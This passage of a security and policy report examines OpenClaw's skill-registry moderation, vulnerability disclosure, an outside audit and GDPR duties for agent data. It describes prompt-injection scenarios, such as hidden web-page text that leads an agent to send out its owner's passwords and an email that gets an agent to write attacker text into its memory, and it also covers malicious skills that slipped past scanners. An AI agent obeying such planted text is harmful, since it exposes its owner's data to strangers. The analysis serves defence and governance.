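Around April 2026, ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month. According to Steinberger, about 460 of them, nearly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly flagged as "suspicious" by an automated check. Assuming a modest ten minutes each, the appeals would have taken about 77 hours, or almost two working weeks for one person. Authors also lost time and perhaps users, and every mistaken flag gives people another reason to ignore later ones.

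Because malicious skills are rare, even a scanner with a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose the 206 malicious verdicts in May were all correct and every other skill was harmless. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless skills would produce about 670 false alarms, more than three for each malicious skill.

We still can't work out how often the scanner is wrong from the 460 appeals. If ClawHub had flagged 1,000 skills in that period and all 460 appeals were justified, at least 46% of the flags would have been mistakes. With 10,000 flags, the minimum would be only 4.6%. The true share could be much higher in either case, because some authors never notice a flag or don't bother to appeal. The appeals also don't show how many malicious skills passed the scan, since their authors have no reason to complain.

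Anthropic publishes slightly more about its own decisions. Its Transparency Hub reports 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026, and 42,000 reversals. The reversal rate of about 11% is useful for judging the appeals process but doesn't cover users who didn't appeal. ClawHub could publish its own counts of appeals and reversals, along with the total number of flags.

Measuring ClawScan's errors properly would require people to review a random sample of skills without seeing its verdicts. A sample of flagged skills would show how many flags were wrong. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a different detector. Among the cases that reviewers could decide, 83% of the flagged skills were malicious. Counting security-testing tools that attackers can also use as correct detections raises the share of correct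 flags to 89%, which cuts the apparent mistakes by about a third.

Measuring missed attacks is harder. If one in 1,000 passed skills were malicious, reviewers who checked 1,000 of them would most likely find one or none. They would need a much larger sample, or they could check more of the skills on which scanners disagree and correct for that in the results. Koc and colleagues suggest a human-reviewed set that concentrates on such disagreements but don't promise to produce it. Outsiders could do this work without waiting for the maintainers, because OpenClaw has released ClawScan with the settings ClawHub uses and updates the public dataset every week.

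Snyk's detection rate depends on how its researchers chose the sample. Its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but the researchers had found those skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so attacks that the scanner missed were unlikely to be in the test.

### Warnings, prior review and private lists

The official MCP registry is much more permissive than ClawHub. It lists MCP servers and where to get them, but doesn't store their code. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but deliberately keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities.

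The official MCP registry requires publishers to prove they control a company's web domain before using it in a server's name, which makes impersonation harder. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves security scanning to the public package registries that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy the list, so each marketplace can choose its own standard. Stacklok, for example, publishes criteria for its catalogue and separates "verified" servers from experimental ones. But a user whose marketplace does no scanning has only the package registry's checks, if any. The official registry marks a bad server as deleted and leaves each marketplace to drop it.

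ClawHub can protect users more directly than the MCP registry because OpenClaw checks it during installation, and a verdict of "malicious" can stop the download. The MCP registry's maintainers expect users to get its entries through other catalogues.

Anthropic reviews software before listing it in its directories. Under its directory policy, it continues to review products after listing them and may require developers to fix problems to stay listed. In Infosecurity Magazine, Walt Powell, a security executive at the IT company CDW, argued that app stores work because Apple and Google control their platforms, and that open-source projects lack this authority. OpenClaw's maintainers have some of this authority. They can't stop people from installing a plugin from GitHub, but they can set any conditions they like for listing one on ClawHub.

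The larger obstacle is volume. ClawHub scans thousands of newly published versions a day. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 versions would take about 333 hours, a day's work for more than 40 full-time reviewers. Human review is more realistic for a small group, and native plugins are the obvious candidates because they run inside the main process. OpenClaw's maintainers are exploring stricter tiers for official packages and trusted publishers. A publisher's reputation shouldn't replace the review, though, as the example of the maintainer's television remote shows.

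Automated review alone will keep missing some attacks. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills three weeks after the NVIDIA announcement, including two that steal data from Macs, though attackers may have published them before the new checks. In November, *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn) found that a malicious copy of a popular skill had passed three security scans and was still listed on skills.sh.

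For an organisation, a private list of approved add-ons is the strongest of these arrangements. Employees can install only what someone has examined, so a new malicious upload to a public registry doesn't reach them unless the reviewer approves it. The list should approve particular versions, because approving only an add-on's name lets in whatever its author publishes next. The organisation has to do the reviewing itself, which a family with one laptop won't do. Most individuals will continue to depend on ClawHub's verdict, so the default for unfinished scans matters most to them.

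## Handling vulnerability reports, fixes and audits among many partners

A private list of approved add-ons protects an organisation against a bad skill, but not against a flaw in OpenClaw itself. Protection against such a flaw depends on whoever finds it, the maintainers who fix it, and often an integrator who has to pass the fix on.

### From private report to patched installation

| Step | Who acts | Where delay enters |
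|---|---|---|
| Intake | A researcher reports the flaw privately on GitHub or by email | Incomplete reports get lower priority |
| Test against the trust model | Maintainers decide whether it counts as a flaw | Volume, about 12 reports a day in early 2026 |
| Fix | Maintainers, sometimes with a patch from the researcher | Reproducing the flaw and writing a test for it |
| Advance notice to partners | Unclear, as there seems to be no public rule | A company without notice starts work only at publication |
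| Release | The release lead | Beta testing; phone and desktop apps can follow later |
| Advisory | Maintainers publish it, and an outside body may number it | Outside assessments can take weeks |
| Downstream update | Integrators, then operators | Rebuilding, testing, and people who don't update |

OpenClaw aims to fix critical flaws within 7 days, high-severity ones within 30 and medium ones within 90, according to a trust page that seems to date from the start of its security programme. In *Incident response*, the maintainers set no deadlines and promise only to prepare critical and high-severity fixes "as fast as practical". Outsiders can't easily check either promise, because a published advisory normally shows when it came out but not when the report arrived.

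OpenClaw's code is public, so an attacker can read a fix as soon as a maintainer adds it, while most operators are still waiting for the release. The maintainers describe security fixes vaguely, which hides them from a casual reader but probably not from an AI model. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes engineers using the company's models to study known flaws and find similar ones elsewhere. An attacker could study a new fix the same way. OpenClaw's *Security Triage* instructions allow for the delay before a release. If the latest release is still affected, maintainers can't close a report just because the main code has the fix.

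The maintainers also try to stop old mistakes from returning. OpenClaw's 148 scanning rules, each based on an advisory, a report or a review finding, run automatically on pull requests. Security fixes usually don't go through pull requests, so they may not be checked unless a maintainer runs the full scan.

Under its release policy, OpenClaw never delays a release because of known flaws in the outside libraries it uses. The fix comes in a later version, and only known malware stops publication. This keeps a minor library problem from holding up an urgent fix, but a stable release can contain a serious flaw that the maintainers know about. They attach a record of these flaws to each release, so an integrator can check it before adopting the new version.

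Many IT departments track flaws by their CVE numbers, which security teams use worldwide. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, an outside company called VulnCheck assigned the number CVE-2026-41377 to a flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.3.31. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded its assessment of that flaw on 29 April, and GCVE dates its assessment of another flaw fixed in the same version to 25 April. A department that waited for CISA's assessments before deciding what was urgent would have started weeks after the fix.

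### The load from January to April 2026

Steinberger published figures for 10 January to 30 April in OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The last column of this table is the difference between the first two.

| | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published | 535 (40.9%) | 14 (12.8%) | 521 (43.4%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57.0%) | 95 (87.2%) | 651 (54.3%) |
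| Neither | 28 (2.1%) | 0 | 28 (2.3%) |

The period lasted 111 days, so the maintainers received an average of 11.8 reports a day, including weekends. If each took an hour to assess, that would be nearly 12 hours of work a day, almost seven of them spent on reports that led nowhere. Most of the maintainers have other jobs. Steinberger writes that security reports used to be rare enough for a team to stop everything and deal with each one, and that "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

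He concludes that a report is more likely to be nonsense the closer it comes to "critical". The figures fit this, but there are two other possible explanations. First, the maintainers define "critical" in two ways. On the trust page, it covers any flaw that lets someone run commands remotely (remote code execution, or RCE). In the incident plan, a critical flaw generally has to let someone cross a trust boundary without logging in, unless attackers are already using it or have compromised a release. A researcher who follows the trust page will rate many more reports critical. Second, maintainers may lower the rating of a real flaw before publishing it. It would then count among the "others", while a rejected report might keep the rating its author chose.

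"Invalid" also covers more than false claims. The triage instructions let maintainers close duplicates, and one version of OpenClaw's policy lets them close a report as invalid if it lacks details such as the exact lines of code. Some of the 746 reports may therefore have described real flaws in too little detail, or flaws that someone else had already reported.

The publication of new advisories has since slowed, from about 4.5 a day in early May to one every two or three days over the summer. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 advisories by 15 May, and OpenClaw counted 647 on 27 August. Steinberger attributes a similar fall in incoming reports to hardening the code. That is probably part of the reason, but researchers may also have moved on to other targets, or maintainers may have become stricter about what they publish.

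### Rejecting reports under the project's own rules

The maintainers decide which vulnerability reports to reject using a trust model they wrote. Two attacks from a web page show how much this can matter.

In late January, researchers at DepthFirst found that a malicious website could steal a user's login token and take full control of the agent, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and the maintainers fixed it. Suppose instead that the website contains hidden text, and that an agent asked to summarise the page obeys it and sends out its owner's passwords. The owner suffers much the same harm, but an early version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* puts this kind of attack, called prompt injection, out of scope, so a maintainer could have closed a report of it as invalid.

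The same policy gives an example of a report to reject, in which an attacker writes malicious text into the agent's memory files and the agent later uses it. The maintainers reason that anyone who can edit those files already controls the installation, so the attacker has gained nothing. This is right if the attacker edits the files directly, but less convincing if a stranger's email causes the agent to write the text into its own memory, since the stranger never had access to the computer. A report of that attack would instead fall under the policy's exclusion for prompt injection.

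Steinberger argues in defence that the maintainers needed a public rule to tell real flaws from OpenClaw working as designed. He lists reports that amount to "plugins execute code" or to pointing out that a setting labelled dangerous is dangerous. Other projects have the same problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January after a flood of worthless reports. A maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits, a security company, says that AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Someone has to define what security a program is meant to provide, and its maintainers know that best.

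Critics mainly object that people don't use OpenClaw the way its trust model assumes. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, contrasts the trusted local computer in the design with the networked installations people run. It cites reports from late March of more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, at least 15,000 of which attackers could take over through known flaws. The early policy excludes "Public Internet Exposure", so a weakness that affects only copies reachable from the internet might not count as a flaw. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* goes further, arguing that OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted text and powerful tools. That claim is close to true under the default settings, but too strong when the sandbox and approvals are on.

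The maintainers' pages may also cause some of the bad reports. On the trust page, they write that "Nothing is out of scope" and that OpenClaw refuses unlisted commands by default, but neither claim matches their other documentation. A researcher who believed the page and then saw a new installation run any command without asking would have good reason to report it, and a maintainer could just as reasonably close the report because OpenClaw now ships that way.

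The trust model is a fair test of whether the code does what the maintainers promised, but not of whether they should have promised more. The maintainers could answer much of the criticism by publishing the number of reports they closed for each reason. If nearly all 746 were duplicates or nonsense, the criticism would apply to few of them. If 200 described working attacks that the policy excludes, operators would want to know what those attacks were. An outside reviewer could also check a random sample of the closed reports. For now, a researcher who disagrees with a rejection can publish the finding or ask a body such as VulnCheck for a CVE number.

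### Who hears about a flaw first

Tencent has a direct security line with OpenClaw, the most explicit arrangement of any partner. Steinberger calls it a "vulnerability-sync line" but doesn't say which way the information goes. If Tencent only uses it to report flaws to OpenClaw, every user benefits. If the maintainers also use it to tell Tencent about unpublished flaws, Tencent can protect its own systems and customers before other companies know about those flaws.

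Other partners may learn of flaws through the maintainers and security contributors they employ. GitHub shows an unpublished advisory only to people with sufficient access and anyone they add, so some of these employees may see one before publication. The ban on sharing anything from the maintainers' channels seems to stop them from warning their employers. It is unclear how that ban fits with a direct line to Tencent.

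In their incident plan, the maintainers say they communicate about a flaw through advisories, release notes and direct contact with the person who reported it. They also promise "coordinated disclosure" for serious flaws, which usually means agreeing on a publication date with the reporter and sometimes with affected companies. They don't say which companies get advance notice, how early they get it, or what they may do with the information.

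Telling integrators about a flaw early helps protect their users. NemoClaw's users depend on NVIDIA for OpenClaw's fixes, so they stay exposed for longer if NVIDIA first hears of a flaw when everyone else does. But each extra person told could leak the flaw, which is a good reason to tell very few integrators. GitHub counted about 81,000 forks, or copies of the code, in August. Most are probably personal copies that nobody maintains, but a flaw reported to even a small share of their owners would not stay secret. Some partners may also have a legal duty to report a flaw to a government soon after they learn of it.

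Other projects have written rules for sharing vulnerabilities before they are made public. Kubernetes has a private list for companies that distribute it, and publishes the conditions for joining. Vulnerabilities reported to the private mailing list for makers of Linux distributions can stay secret for at most 14 days. OpenClaw could adopt similar rules and name the companies on its list. A small integrator could then apply to join, and customers could check whether their supplier gets early warning.

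Integrators outside the group have a harder job after publication. One that has modified OpenClaw can either adopt the whole new release or find the change that fixes the flaw and copy it. A release may be large. Version 2026.8.2 alone contained 784 pull requests, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2*. The individual fix can also be hard to find. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* reports that a search through a public database for the fixes to all 602 advisories failed to find 130 of them. The maintainers may have fixed all 130, but an outsider would have trouble locating the right code.

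### The Trail of Bits audit

OpenClaw had an outside audit in the summer of 2026 through Patch the Planet, the programme OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws recorded in 27 private advisories. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, with none critical. The maintainers fixed everything they considered actionable in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Version 2026.8.1 came out on 30 August, about three weeks before the project published its account, so operators had time to update before attackers could read about the findings.

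Trail of Bits used AI to search for flaws and had its own experts review the results. The programme normally offers a project one engineer for a week, and the engineer agrees with the maintainers beforehand on where to look. If OpenClaw got those terms, the audit can't have covered the whole codebase in depth. It found 24 flaws, and others probably remain.

Several of the flaws had similar causes. In some cases, permissions didn't carry over when a request passed through several steps. For example, a user allowed only to read files could ask one agent to pass a job to another agent that was allowed to delete them. In others, OpenClaw used more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule that blocked one name could miss another. Trail of Bits also found cases where OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one. Finally, a long task could keep running with access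 an administrator had withdrawn. These are all ordinary programming mistakes, which the maintainers could fix without making the model better at resisting hostile text.

Trail of Bits has reported 2,055 issues across the programme's 72 codebases, an average of about 29 each. OpenClaw's total is close to that average, but the codebases differ so much in size that the comparison means little. Its maintainers responded unusually quickly. Across the programme, projects have accepted patches for only 23% of the issues.

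The audit was independent of most maintainers but not of OpenAI, which supplies the programme's models and employs Steinberger. Trail of Bits has its own reputation to protect, and there is no sign that OpenAI influenced the results. The larger limitation is that the programme's engineers check each finding against the project's own threat model before reporting it. The audit is therefore good evidence of how well the code protects against the threats the maintainers promise to address, but it couldn't settle the dispute over the threats they exclude.

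### Why 647 advisories don't measure safety

On 27 August, OpenClaw had 647 published advisories and Hermes Agent had none. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that these counts are not "a comparative safety score" and note that other organisations have published CVEs for Hermes.

The number of advisories depends heavily on how many people are looking for flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that 470 advisories arrived in three waves between 31 January and 15 April, the first from a coordinated audit that produced 73. Fort writes in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company's automated system found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks. OpenClaw didn't become less safe when AISLE started looking, and if nobody had run such a system on Hermes, its flaws would still be there without advisories.

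The trust model also affects the count. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that an agent gives to its model, which is where prompt injection enters. The number is probably low because OpenClaw's maintainers don't normally treat prompt injection as a flaw in their code, not because the risk is minor. If Hermes's developers defined a flaw differently, the two totals would measure different things even if the same researchers had examined both programs.

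The total also doesn't show how many flaws an operator faces today. An operator with the latest version may be safe from nearly all 647, while one who installed OpenClaw in January and never updated may be exposed to hundreds. In a fairer comparison, one team would spend the same amount of time on OpenClaw and Hermes, use one definition of a flaw for both, and record how many serious flaws it found and how long each project took to fix them.

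### Update channels and the speed of updates

OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes four update channels that operators can choose from. Stable is the regular version, beta gets new releases first, and dev follows the main code and is unsuitable for real work. Extended-stable is for people who want fixes without frequent new features. Each month, the maintainers build it by taking an earlier release and adding security and reliability fixes from later ones.

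In *On the Road to LTS*, OpenClaw's maintainers promise to support each extended-stable version until the next one appears, and for at least a month. This is not yet long-term support (LTS), although ClawBeat labels version 2026.7.33 "LTS". Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, supports its long-term releases for five years. If a hospital takes three months to approve new software, its version of OpenClaw could lose support before anyone is allowed to install it.

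On the extended-stable channel, OpenClaw tells users about new versions but never installs them. This suits companies that test updates first, but it is risky for people who ignore notices. The channel also leaves out the phone and desktop apps. One of OpenClaw's first three advisories concerned the Mac app, according to Techzine, and extended-stable would not deliver a fix for a flaw like that.

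There is little evidence on how quickly operators install updates. The best comes from an internet scan by the company SecurityScorecard, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February. SecurityScorecard found exposed OpenClaw control panels at 28,663 internet addresses and judged 12,812 installations open to takeover. Many were running old versions although fixes were available. The maintainers had fixed the token-stealing flaw less than two weeks earlier, so some of the operators were only a little late. SiliconANGLE also gives the exploitable share as 63%, but 12,812 is 45% of 28,663, so the two figures probably use different totals.

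According to the late-March reports cited in *ASTELD*, 15,000 of 500,000 copies, or 3%, were directly exploitable. This does not establish that the share fell from 45%, because the two counts may have used different definitions of an exposed copy and tested for different flaws. The number of vulnerable copies had not fallen. Both counts leave out laptops that aren't reachable from the internet, whose owners may update faster or slower.

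The Foundation could probably produce better figures. If the default update check includes the installed version, the Foundation could publish the share of active copies that have a critical fix after 7, 30 and 90 days. If it doesn't, the npm library's public download counts for each version would roughly show how quickly people fetch a fix, but not how many old copies are still running.

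## Assigning responsibility for personal data

OpenClaw's daily update check includes the installed version, so the Foundation could measure how quickly fixes spread. It couldn't follow one copy from day to day, because the request has no identifier. The check is a tiny part of the data that leaves a typical installation. Most personal data goes to chat services and the model provider, and a lot of it builds up on the operator's disk.

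| Data | Who receives it | Who chose the default | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | The chat service and everyone in the chat | The operator, who connected the account | The sender or the service, within the service's rules |
| Prompts, including emails and files | The model provider | The operator chose the provider; OpenClaw's maintainers decide what the harness sends | The provider, under its terms |
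| Memory files | The operator's machine | Maintainers (automatic saving is on) | The operator |
| Transcripts | The operator's machine | Maintainers | The operator, though deleting a session normally leaves an archive copy |
| Audit log | The operator's machine | Maintainers (30-day limit) | OpenClaw clears old entries in batches |
| Anything an add-on sends out | Whoever the add-on contacts | The add-on's author | That recipient |
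| Records of add-on installations | ClawHub | Maintainers (on for anyone logged in) | The user, by deleting the ClawHub account |
| Version checks | The Foundation | Maintainers (on) | The Foundation, which can't pick out one user's records; they expire after three months |

The audit log reveals less than the transcripts. According to OpenClaw's *Provenance*, it records who acted, the type of action and its outcome, but never message text or file names.

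The model provider often receives the most revealing collection of personal data. An agent can send it parts of the operator's mail and chats, along with files from the computer, while the mail and chat services each hold only their own data. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that a language model shared by many tasks can become a collection point for data about people who have no connection to one another.

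### What the Foundation receives

The maintainers call the version check "the only request an install makes to the Foundation by default". The request includes the OpenClaw version, the operating system, the processor type, the version of Node.js (the software OpenClaw runs on), and whether it came from the Gateway or the command line. Traffic to model providers and chat services goes straight to those companies. Statistics on feature use are off unless the operator turns them on.

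According to OpenClaw's description of the service, the Foundation also stores an approximate location, which comes from the network company Cloudflare rather than from the request. It keeps the country, region, city and time zone for three months but does not store the IP address. DO_NOT_TRACK, a common privacy setting, stops the feature statistics but not the check or the location record. An operator who wants to send nothing has to turn off the automatic check and remember to look for security fixes.

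The maintainers' statement needs a qualification for people who use the registry. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* explains that when a logged-in ClawHub user installs an add-on from the command line, the program reports the add-on's name and version by default. The name alone can be sensitive, for example if the add-on helps people manage diabetes. Users can turn this reporting off. The Foundation's server can also receive reports on whether an update succeeded. The maintainers intend to turn these on by default, but it is unclear whether any released version sends them.

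### What the agent remembers and what "forget" removes

OpenClaw stores memory in ordinary text files, with one for the user's preferences and relationships, another for long-term facts, and others for daily notes. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits, it silently reminds the agent to save anything important. A scheduled process called "dreaming" later moves some of the notes into long-term memory. Both the reminder and dreaming are on by default, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*.

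Long-term memories have no expiry date. OpenClaw also loads the long-term memory file at the start of a session, so the provider of a hosted model can receive the same fact many times.

The command "openclaw memory forget" removes memories that came from chosen conversations. It also clears copies from the search index and stops OpenClaw from learning the same things again from those conversations. This is more thorough than deleting a line from a file by hand. But OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* lists a good deal that it leaves behind:

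- the original transcripts and their archives
- paraphrases, the agent's direct edits to files, and older memories with no recorded source
- backups, exports and anything other plugins have stored
- the memories of other agents, unless the operator repeats the process for each one

The command can't remove the model provider's copies either. It selects whole conversations, not individual facts about a person. An operator can choose every conversation that someone took part in, but the command does not search memories for a name. The hardest data to remove is therefore about people whom others discussed but who never wrote a message. The maintainers disclose these limits and warn operators not to treat the command as proof of regulatory compliance.

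### Controllers and processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data for a controller and follows its instructions. "Processing" includes almost anything people do with data, even storing it. A company's role depends on what it does with particular data, so it can be a controller for some data and a processor for the rest.

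AEPD suggests starting with the people who might do the agent's job. If a company's agent books staff travel, the company has the same duties as if an office assistant had booked it. If an outside firm runs the agent, that firm is like a travel agency the company has hired, and is a processor.

A company that runs OpenClaw for its staff is therefore a controller. It has to tell people how it uses their data, keep the data no longer than necessary and respond when they ask to see or erase it. The staff have these rights too, since transcripts can show what each employee asked the agent. The company also needs a contract with its model provider, which is normally a processor. If the provider uses the prompts to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use.

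Many of the largest providers are in the United States, so the company also needs a legal basis for sending data there. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (September 2026) reported that a US Supreme Court ruling threatens the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which many companies use for these transfers. AEPD advises controllers without valid safeguards to redesign the agent or choose another.

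An integrator that hosts OpenClaw for a company is usually that company's processor. Any model provider the integrator hires becomes a sub-processor, and the company is entitled to know about that provider. The integrator is a controller when it uses the data for its own purposes, such as studying conversations to improve its product. An integrator that only supplies software for customers to run themselves, as NVIDIA does with NemoClaw, is neither controller nor processor for their conversations, but it is responsible for any personal data in the usage reports it collects.

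The Foundation is probably a controller for ClawHub accounts, and perhaps for version checks while its server handles IP addresses. It is unlikely to be one for operators' conversations, because it doesn't decide whether to start anyone's agent or what the agent is for. It also never sees the conversations, but that alone doesn't rule out responsibility. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the administrator of a Facebook page shared responsibility for visitors' data that only Facebook could access, but that administrator had chosen to open the page and had helped define the visitor statistics.

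The GDPR usually doesn't apply to a person running an agent at home. If it did, that person would be a controller, because they also decide why and how the agent uses personal data.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not cover a person's "purely personal or household activity". Someone who uses OpenClaw to sort family email is probably exempt, even though the email contains other people's data.

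The Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against a Swedish parish worker who had published web pages about her colleagues, including one colleague's foot injury. The exemption didn't apply because anyone on the internet could read the pages. The court also ruled that the injury counted as health data. In 2014 it decided that a home security camera was outside the exemption because it also filmed the street. By this reasoning, an operator whose agent posts summaries on a public site would probably lose the exemption for that use, as would a freelancer who uses a home agent to answer clients.

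The exemption covers the individual but not the companies that supply the means of processing personal data, so a model provider or hosting company has its own duties even when its customer has none.

The exemption is sensible because few people would want to write a privacy notice before reading a relative's email. However, it suits an address book better than an agent that can search and combine years of other people's messages.

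### Why the duty to set private defaults rarely reaches the authors

Article 25 of the GDPR requires "data protection by default", which means that a system should process only the personal data necessary for each purpose unless someone chooses otherwise. The rule covers how much data the system collects, how long it keeps it and who can see it. The article places this duty on the controller. The GDPR's introductory text says only that product makers should be encouraged to consider data protection when they design their products.

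This division makes some sense, because which data is necessary depends on the agent's purpose. A novelist may want a research assistant that stores everything, while a clinic's booking agent should probably delete most conversations within weeks. OpenClaw's maintainers can't know which an operator is building. The AEPD therefore treats choosing and configuring the agent as the controller's job, and tells controllers to avoid a "default memory" of unnecessary data.

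A company that installs OpenClaw and changes nothing could therefore break the law through a setting the maintainers chose, and the regulator would pursue the company. The maintainers would be affected only indirectly, if enough adopters complained or switched to other software. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD (2026), encourages such pressure by telling organisations to select agents with privacy built in by design and by default. This pressure may work when a large integrator asks for a change, but a small firm has little influence over a project that sells nothing. Product security law, however, may apply to software makers more directly.

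When someone runs OpenClaw at home, the GDPR usually requires no one to choose private default settings, because the operator is exempt and the software's developers aren't controllers. Home users are also the people most likely to keep the settings it ships with.

### What data protection authorities said in 2026

The Dutch authority issued an early warning about OpenClaw on 12 February. It called such agents a "Trojan horse" and urged users and companies to keep them off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026).

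AEPD published its guidance the same month. It covers AI agents in general, addresses controllers and processors, and leaves out home use. Under one of its tests, an agent should not combine three things without human supervision: reading untrusted content, having access to sensitive information, and acting automatically. AEPD gives an agent that answers email by itself as an example of a configuration to forbid. A general-purpose OpenClaw agent with an inbox can do all three on its default settings. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office had already published a similar analysis.

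The PCPD (2026) issued an alert about OpenClaw to organisations and the public on 16 March. It warned that agents generally have wider access by default than chatbots, and advised people to grant only the access a task needs, download the latest official version and avoid third-party ones. This protects well against fake copies, but anyone who follows it literally would avoid NemoClaw, which has its sandbox on, and install the original, which has it off. Better advice would be to get each version from its own publisher and check the settings.

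The PCPD's August guidance is more detailed. It says the organisation using an AI agent remains accountable because the agent is not a legal person. It also recommends a maximum retention period for personal data, including data in long-term memory. OpenClaw doesn't set one. Five of the guidance's nine recommendations, on excessive collection, accuracy, retention, new uses of data, and security, also apply to individuals. Hong Kong law has its own exemption for household affairs, so for a purely private user these five are probably closer to advice than to duties.

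The Dutch, Spanish and Hong Kong authorities all addressed their advice to users of agents. An EU authority that wanted a shorter memory in every copy of OpenClaw would probably have to persuade the maintainers, because the GDPR gives it little power to order authors to change software they don't run.

### A group chat about a neighbour's health

Suppose eight neighbours in an EU country use a WhatsApp group to arrange help for an elderly man who isn't in the group. Their messages mention his diabetes and a recent fall. One neighbour has her OpenClaw agent summarise the chat each evening, using a hosted model and a community skill from ClawHub.

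WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the members' devices can decrypt them. The agent reads them through one member's account and sends the text to the model provider. A transcript stays on that member's computer, and the agent may save a note about the man's condition.

In August, OpenClaw stopped loading the operator's private long-term memory into shared chats, and its automatic recall between conversations excludes groups. These measures help keep the neighbour's secrets out of the group, but they don't keep the man's details from the provider.

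The table compares her duties under the GDPR with those of a home-care company that runs the same agent on its staff's group chat.

| Party | Neighbour runs the agent privately | Care company runs it for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probably exempt | Controller: needs a legal basis and a further ground for using health data, must inform the man, limit storage and answer his requests |
| Model provider | Must protect the data and justify any use of its own | Processor under a contract, and a controller for any use of its own |
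| Skill's author | No duties if the skill only instructs the agent; has duties if it sends data to the author | The same, and the company must find out which applies |
| WhatsApp | Responsible for its own service, not for the summary | The same |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Responsible for its own records, not for the chat | The same |

ClawHub can pass a skill that sends data elsewhere if the skill's description discloses this, so either operator has to read the description and preferably the skill's files too.

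If the neighbour runs the agent, the man has almost nobody to turn to. She is probably exempt, although other national privacy laws might help him. The provider holds the text under her account and may be unable to find the parts about him. The skill's author may be known only by a username. The man did not agree to the summaries, even if every member of the group did.

If the company runs it, the man knows whom to ask, but the company will struggle to do what he asks. It can't select him as a participant in the "forget" command because he never took part in the chat. It would have to find every conversation about him, run the command for each agent, search the transcripts, notes and backups by hand, and ask the provider to delete its copies.

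The company would do better to limit what the agent receives. In AEPD's example, an agent checking whether an employee is on a guest list could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. Here, the agent could read a shared rota instead of the chat. AEPD also suggests using small language models to filter data between steps, so a small model on the company's computer could remove names and diagnoses before the hosted model receives the text. The small model would miss some of these details, but the provider would receive much less personal data.

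### How much privacy comes from running locally

OpenClaw's maintainers promise "your agent, your machine, your rules". The promise largely holds for the Foundation, which can't read, sell or lose conversations it never receives. Operators can also open the memory files to see what the agent has stored about people, and they can choose a model provider whose terms they accept. A company that hosts both the agent and its memory normally holds far more personal data than the Foundation does.

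But usually only the Gateway runs locally, while the model runs on someone else's servers. Data can also leave through services that agents use. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes how a badly configured database at Moltbook, the separate social network for agents, exposed over 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Keeping the Gateway on a laptop could not protect data already sent to Moltbook.

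Running the model locally as well removes the largest flow of data to outside parties. The AEPD writes that if an agent runs entirely on the controller's own systems, no further analysis of other parties' roles is needed. Few personal agents are that isolated, since most still use chat apps, websites and add-ons. A local model can also have a hosted fallback. OpenClaw, for example, uses the conversation's model and its fallbacks to save memories, so an operator who wants to keep that work on the machine has to choose local fallbacks too.

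A local model may also be easier to trick, because the best models are usually too large for a home computer. The maintainers advise using the best models to read mail from strangers. An operator who switches to a weaker model to keep email from a provider may make it easier for an attacker to get the agent to send that email out. The sandbox and a short tool list matter even more in that case.

Using a local model mostly benefits the operator. If the neighbour used one, the elderly man's details would be safer, but he still wouldn't know that her agent had them, and he would no longer have even a model provider to complain to.

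## Working out whom the law holds responsible

The GDPR rarely applies to the maintainers who wrote a default, but EU product law comes closer to covering them. Under the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), companies that sell software will have to ship it with secure default settings from 11 December 2027. Organisations that give software away have much lighter duties.

### Manufacturers and stewards

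Under the Act, a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The manufacturer's duties apply only to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying a product for free can still count as commercial activity, but a non-profit's development of open-source software normally doesn't.

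An open-source software steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Individuals can't be stewards, and neither can volunteer groups without a legal entity.

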